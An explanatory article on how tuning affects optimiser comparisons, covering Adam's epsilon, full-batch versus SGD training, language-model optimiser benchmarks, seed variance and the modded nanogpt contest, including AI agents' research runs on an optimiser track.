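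Wilson and colleagues tuned the step size and its decay over time but left the other settings at their defaults. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019), Choi, Shallue and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the original code. Tuning only the initial step size reproduced the worse test errors of Adam and RMSProp. When they also tuned momentum and a constant called ε, all four optimisers they compared had almost the same test error.

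The constant ε is there to prevent division by zero. Adam's full step is

s × m / (√v + ε)

and the usual value of ε is 0.00000001. If ε is much larger than √v, the step is close to (s/ε) × m, which is SGD with momentum. Adam can therefore imitate SGD with momentum if the search covers large enough values of ε, and with enough tuning it should never do worse. Choi and colleagues confirmed this in all their comparisons, to within measurement error. They searched over ε and s/ε instead of ε and s, because a larger ε needs a larger step size.

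This does more to settle which method to use than to settle the dispute about implicit bias. For one ImageNet network, the best ε for a variant of Adam was 9,475, which practically turns off the adaptive part. Tuning had removed the behaviour that Wilson and colleagues objected to, so the result doesn't show that it is harmless. On CIFAR-10, however, tuning only the learning-rate schedule over a wider range was also enough to make the test errors equal, so at least some of the original difference there came from a poor schedule.

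Both sets of results can be right because, as Choi and colleagues point out, Adam with its default ε and Adam with a tuned ε are effectively different optimisers. They also caution that their results apply to searches of tens to hundreds of runs, and that they did not vary the batch size. Someone who can do only a few runs may still get the original ranking.

### Does SGD need its noise?

*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* reports that full-batch descent reached only 36.7% accuracy on its training images, while SGD reached 100%. The obvious explanation for full-batch descent's poor test accuracy is therefore that it had not fit the training images well, but the paper attributes it to a lack of small-batch noise.

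The full-batch and SGD runs also differed in much more than noise. Full-batch descent trained on 5,000 images instead of 50,000 and used a step size of 0.001, a fifth of the smallest SGD step size. If it ran for the same 80 passes, it took 80 steps, compared with about 125,000 for SGD with batches of 32. Despite its poor accuracy, full-batch descent had the smallest generalisation gap, at 3.95 percentage points.

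Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested full-batch training with enough steps and suitable settings. They trained ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with random crops and flips.

| Training method | Passes | Steps | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
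| Full batch, longer with a gentler schedule | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Clipping shortens the gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit, here 0.25. This makes training more stable, although the loss can still jump suddenly. With clipping, full-batch training reached about the same training loss as SGD. By then it had closed 18.4 of the 20.3 percentage points between them, so most of the original gap was probably due to poorer optimisation, and only the remaining 1.9 points are good evidence of implicit bias.

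To close that last gap, they added a penalty based on earlier theory about SGD. When SGD takes steps of size s, it behaves approximately as if it were minimising

training loss + (s/4) × (average squared length of the gradient on each batch)

Suppose a model has one weight and is trained on two batches. At one minimum, the loss has a slope of +1 on the first batch and −1 on the second, and these cancel in the full gradient. At another minimum, both slopes are zero. Ordinary full-batch descent can stop at either, but the average squared slope is 1 at the first minimum and 0 at the second. The penalty on this average therefore favours solutions where the slope is small on each batch separately.

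Adding the penalty to SGD raised its accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, which is within the variation between runs. This fits the idea that SGD already has this bias. Adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradient was not a good substitute, giving an accuracy of 61.41% or 79.25%, depending on the type of noise. The small-batch advantage was therefore partly real, but changing the training objective could produce it without any noise.

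Another of their results shows how an untuned baseline can reverse a ranking. Without random crops and flips, full-batch training with clipping and the penalty reached 89.17%, while SGD at its usual settings reached 84.32%. After Geiping and colleagues retuned SGD, it reached 90.07%. They trained on all 50,000 images, so they probably made some of their choices using the same test images that gave these accuracies. That makes differences of a few tenths of a percentage point less reliable, but it can't explain a rise from 75% to nearly 96%.

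### How much faster are new optimisers?

Papers often report that a new optimiser trains language models twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues tested ten alternatives to AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. On the smaller models, they tuned one setting at a time, as Kim and colleagues did, and kept a change only if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They used the results to predict good settings for the largest model. When they checked the predictions for AdamW with a full search, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best the search found.

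To measure speed, they fitted AdamW's loss with the formula

loss = α / D^B + β

where D is the number of training tokens and α, B and β are constants fitted separately for each model size. They then calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimiser's loss. If the other optimiser used 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

Tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. A new optimiser could therefore appear to double the speed because the baseline had a poor learning rate. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the best were about 1.1 times as fast on a model with 1.2 billion weights. Methods such as Muon that treat each layer as a matrix can use up to 10% more computation per step, so they may save almost no computation at that size.

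Using the same settings for every optimiser would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, a sign-based method, and 0.1 for AdamW. Wen and colleagues report that matrix methods can also beat AdamW in AlgoPerf, a competition that compares training methods across several tasks.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models and ranked the optimisers differently. For models with 720 million weights, the best optimisers were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW, and MARS, which reduces the noise in each update. Both beat Muon, which beat MARS in the other benchmark.

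Batch size probably explains part of the disagreement. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning on small models with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Averaging out noise helps more when batches are small, but MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved with larger ones, so batch size can't explain all of the disagreement. The tuning also differed. Semenov and colleagues mostly chose settings for one training length and kept them for longer runs, and they used lower learning rates on their larger models. Neither ranking is likely to hold at every batch size and training length.

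Wen and colleagues also found that training and held-out losses followed roughly the same trend for every optimiser, so Muon's different implicit bias had little visible effect on held-out loss. This is weak evidence about over-parameterised networks, because the longest runs of the 1.2-billion-weight model used 193 billion tokens, about 160 per weight.

### Lucky seeds

Differences between good optimisers are now so small that random variation between runs can change their ranking. Suppose the target is a loss of 3.28, and a method's runs have a mean of 3.282 and a standard deviation of 0.002. On average the method misses the target, but about one run in six reaches it. Someone who runs ten seeds has an 82% chance of getting at least one successful run to report.

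The rules of *modded nanogpt*, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, guard against lucky runs. Entrants must submit enough runs to show that their mean loss is at most 3.28, at a significance level below 0.01. If the standard deviation across runs is 0.002, four runs must average about 3.2755 or lower to pass a standard test, while sixteen runs can average 3.2787.

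A newer track of the contest compares optimisers specifically. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), it fixes the model, data and architecture, and entrants try to reach a target validation loss in the fewest steps. They can change only the optimiser and related settings such as the starting weights and learning rate. Results must again pass a statistical test, so one lucky run is not enough. There is no time limit, so the ranking does not account for how long each step takes.

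In May 2026, Prime Intellect reported that two AI coding agents had carried out about 10,000 training runs on this track. Their best entry needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The statistical test protects against lucky seeds, but not against settings that happen to suit the validation text, on which thousands of runs were scored. A final test on text not used in those runs would show how much of the gain carries over.

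The agents also made mistakes that the protocol is meant to prevent. They sometimes rejected a new optimiser without retuning the learning rate, and one stopped runs before the learning rate had finished falling. They tended to add components without checking whether the old ones still helped. In one case, removing components one at a time and retuning some settings cut about 20 steps from the record, because some of the additions had been slowing training.
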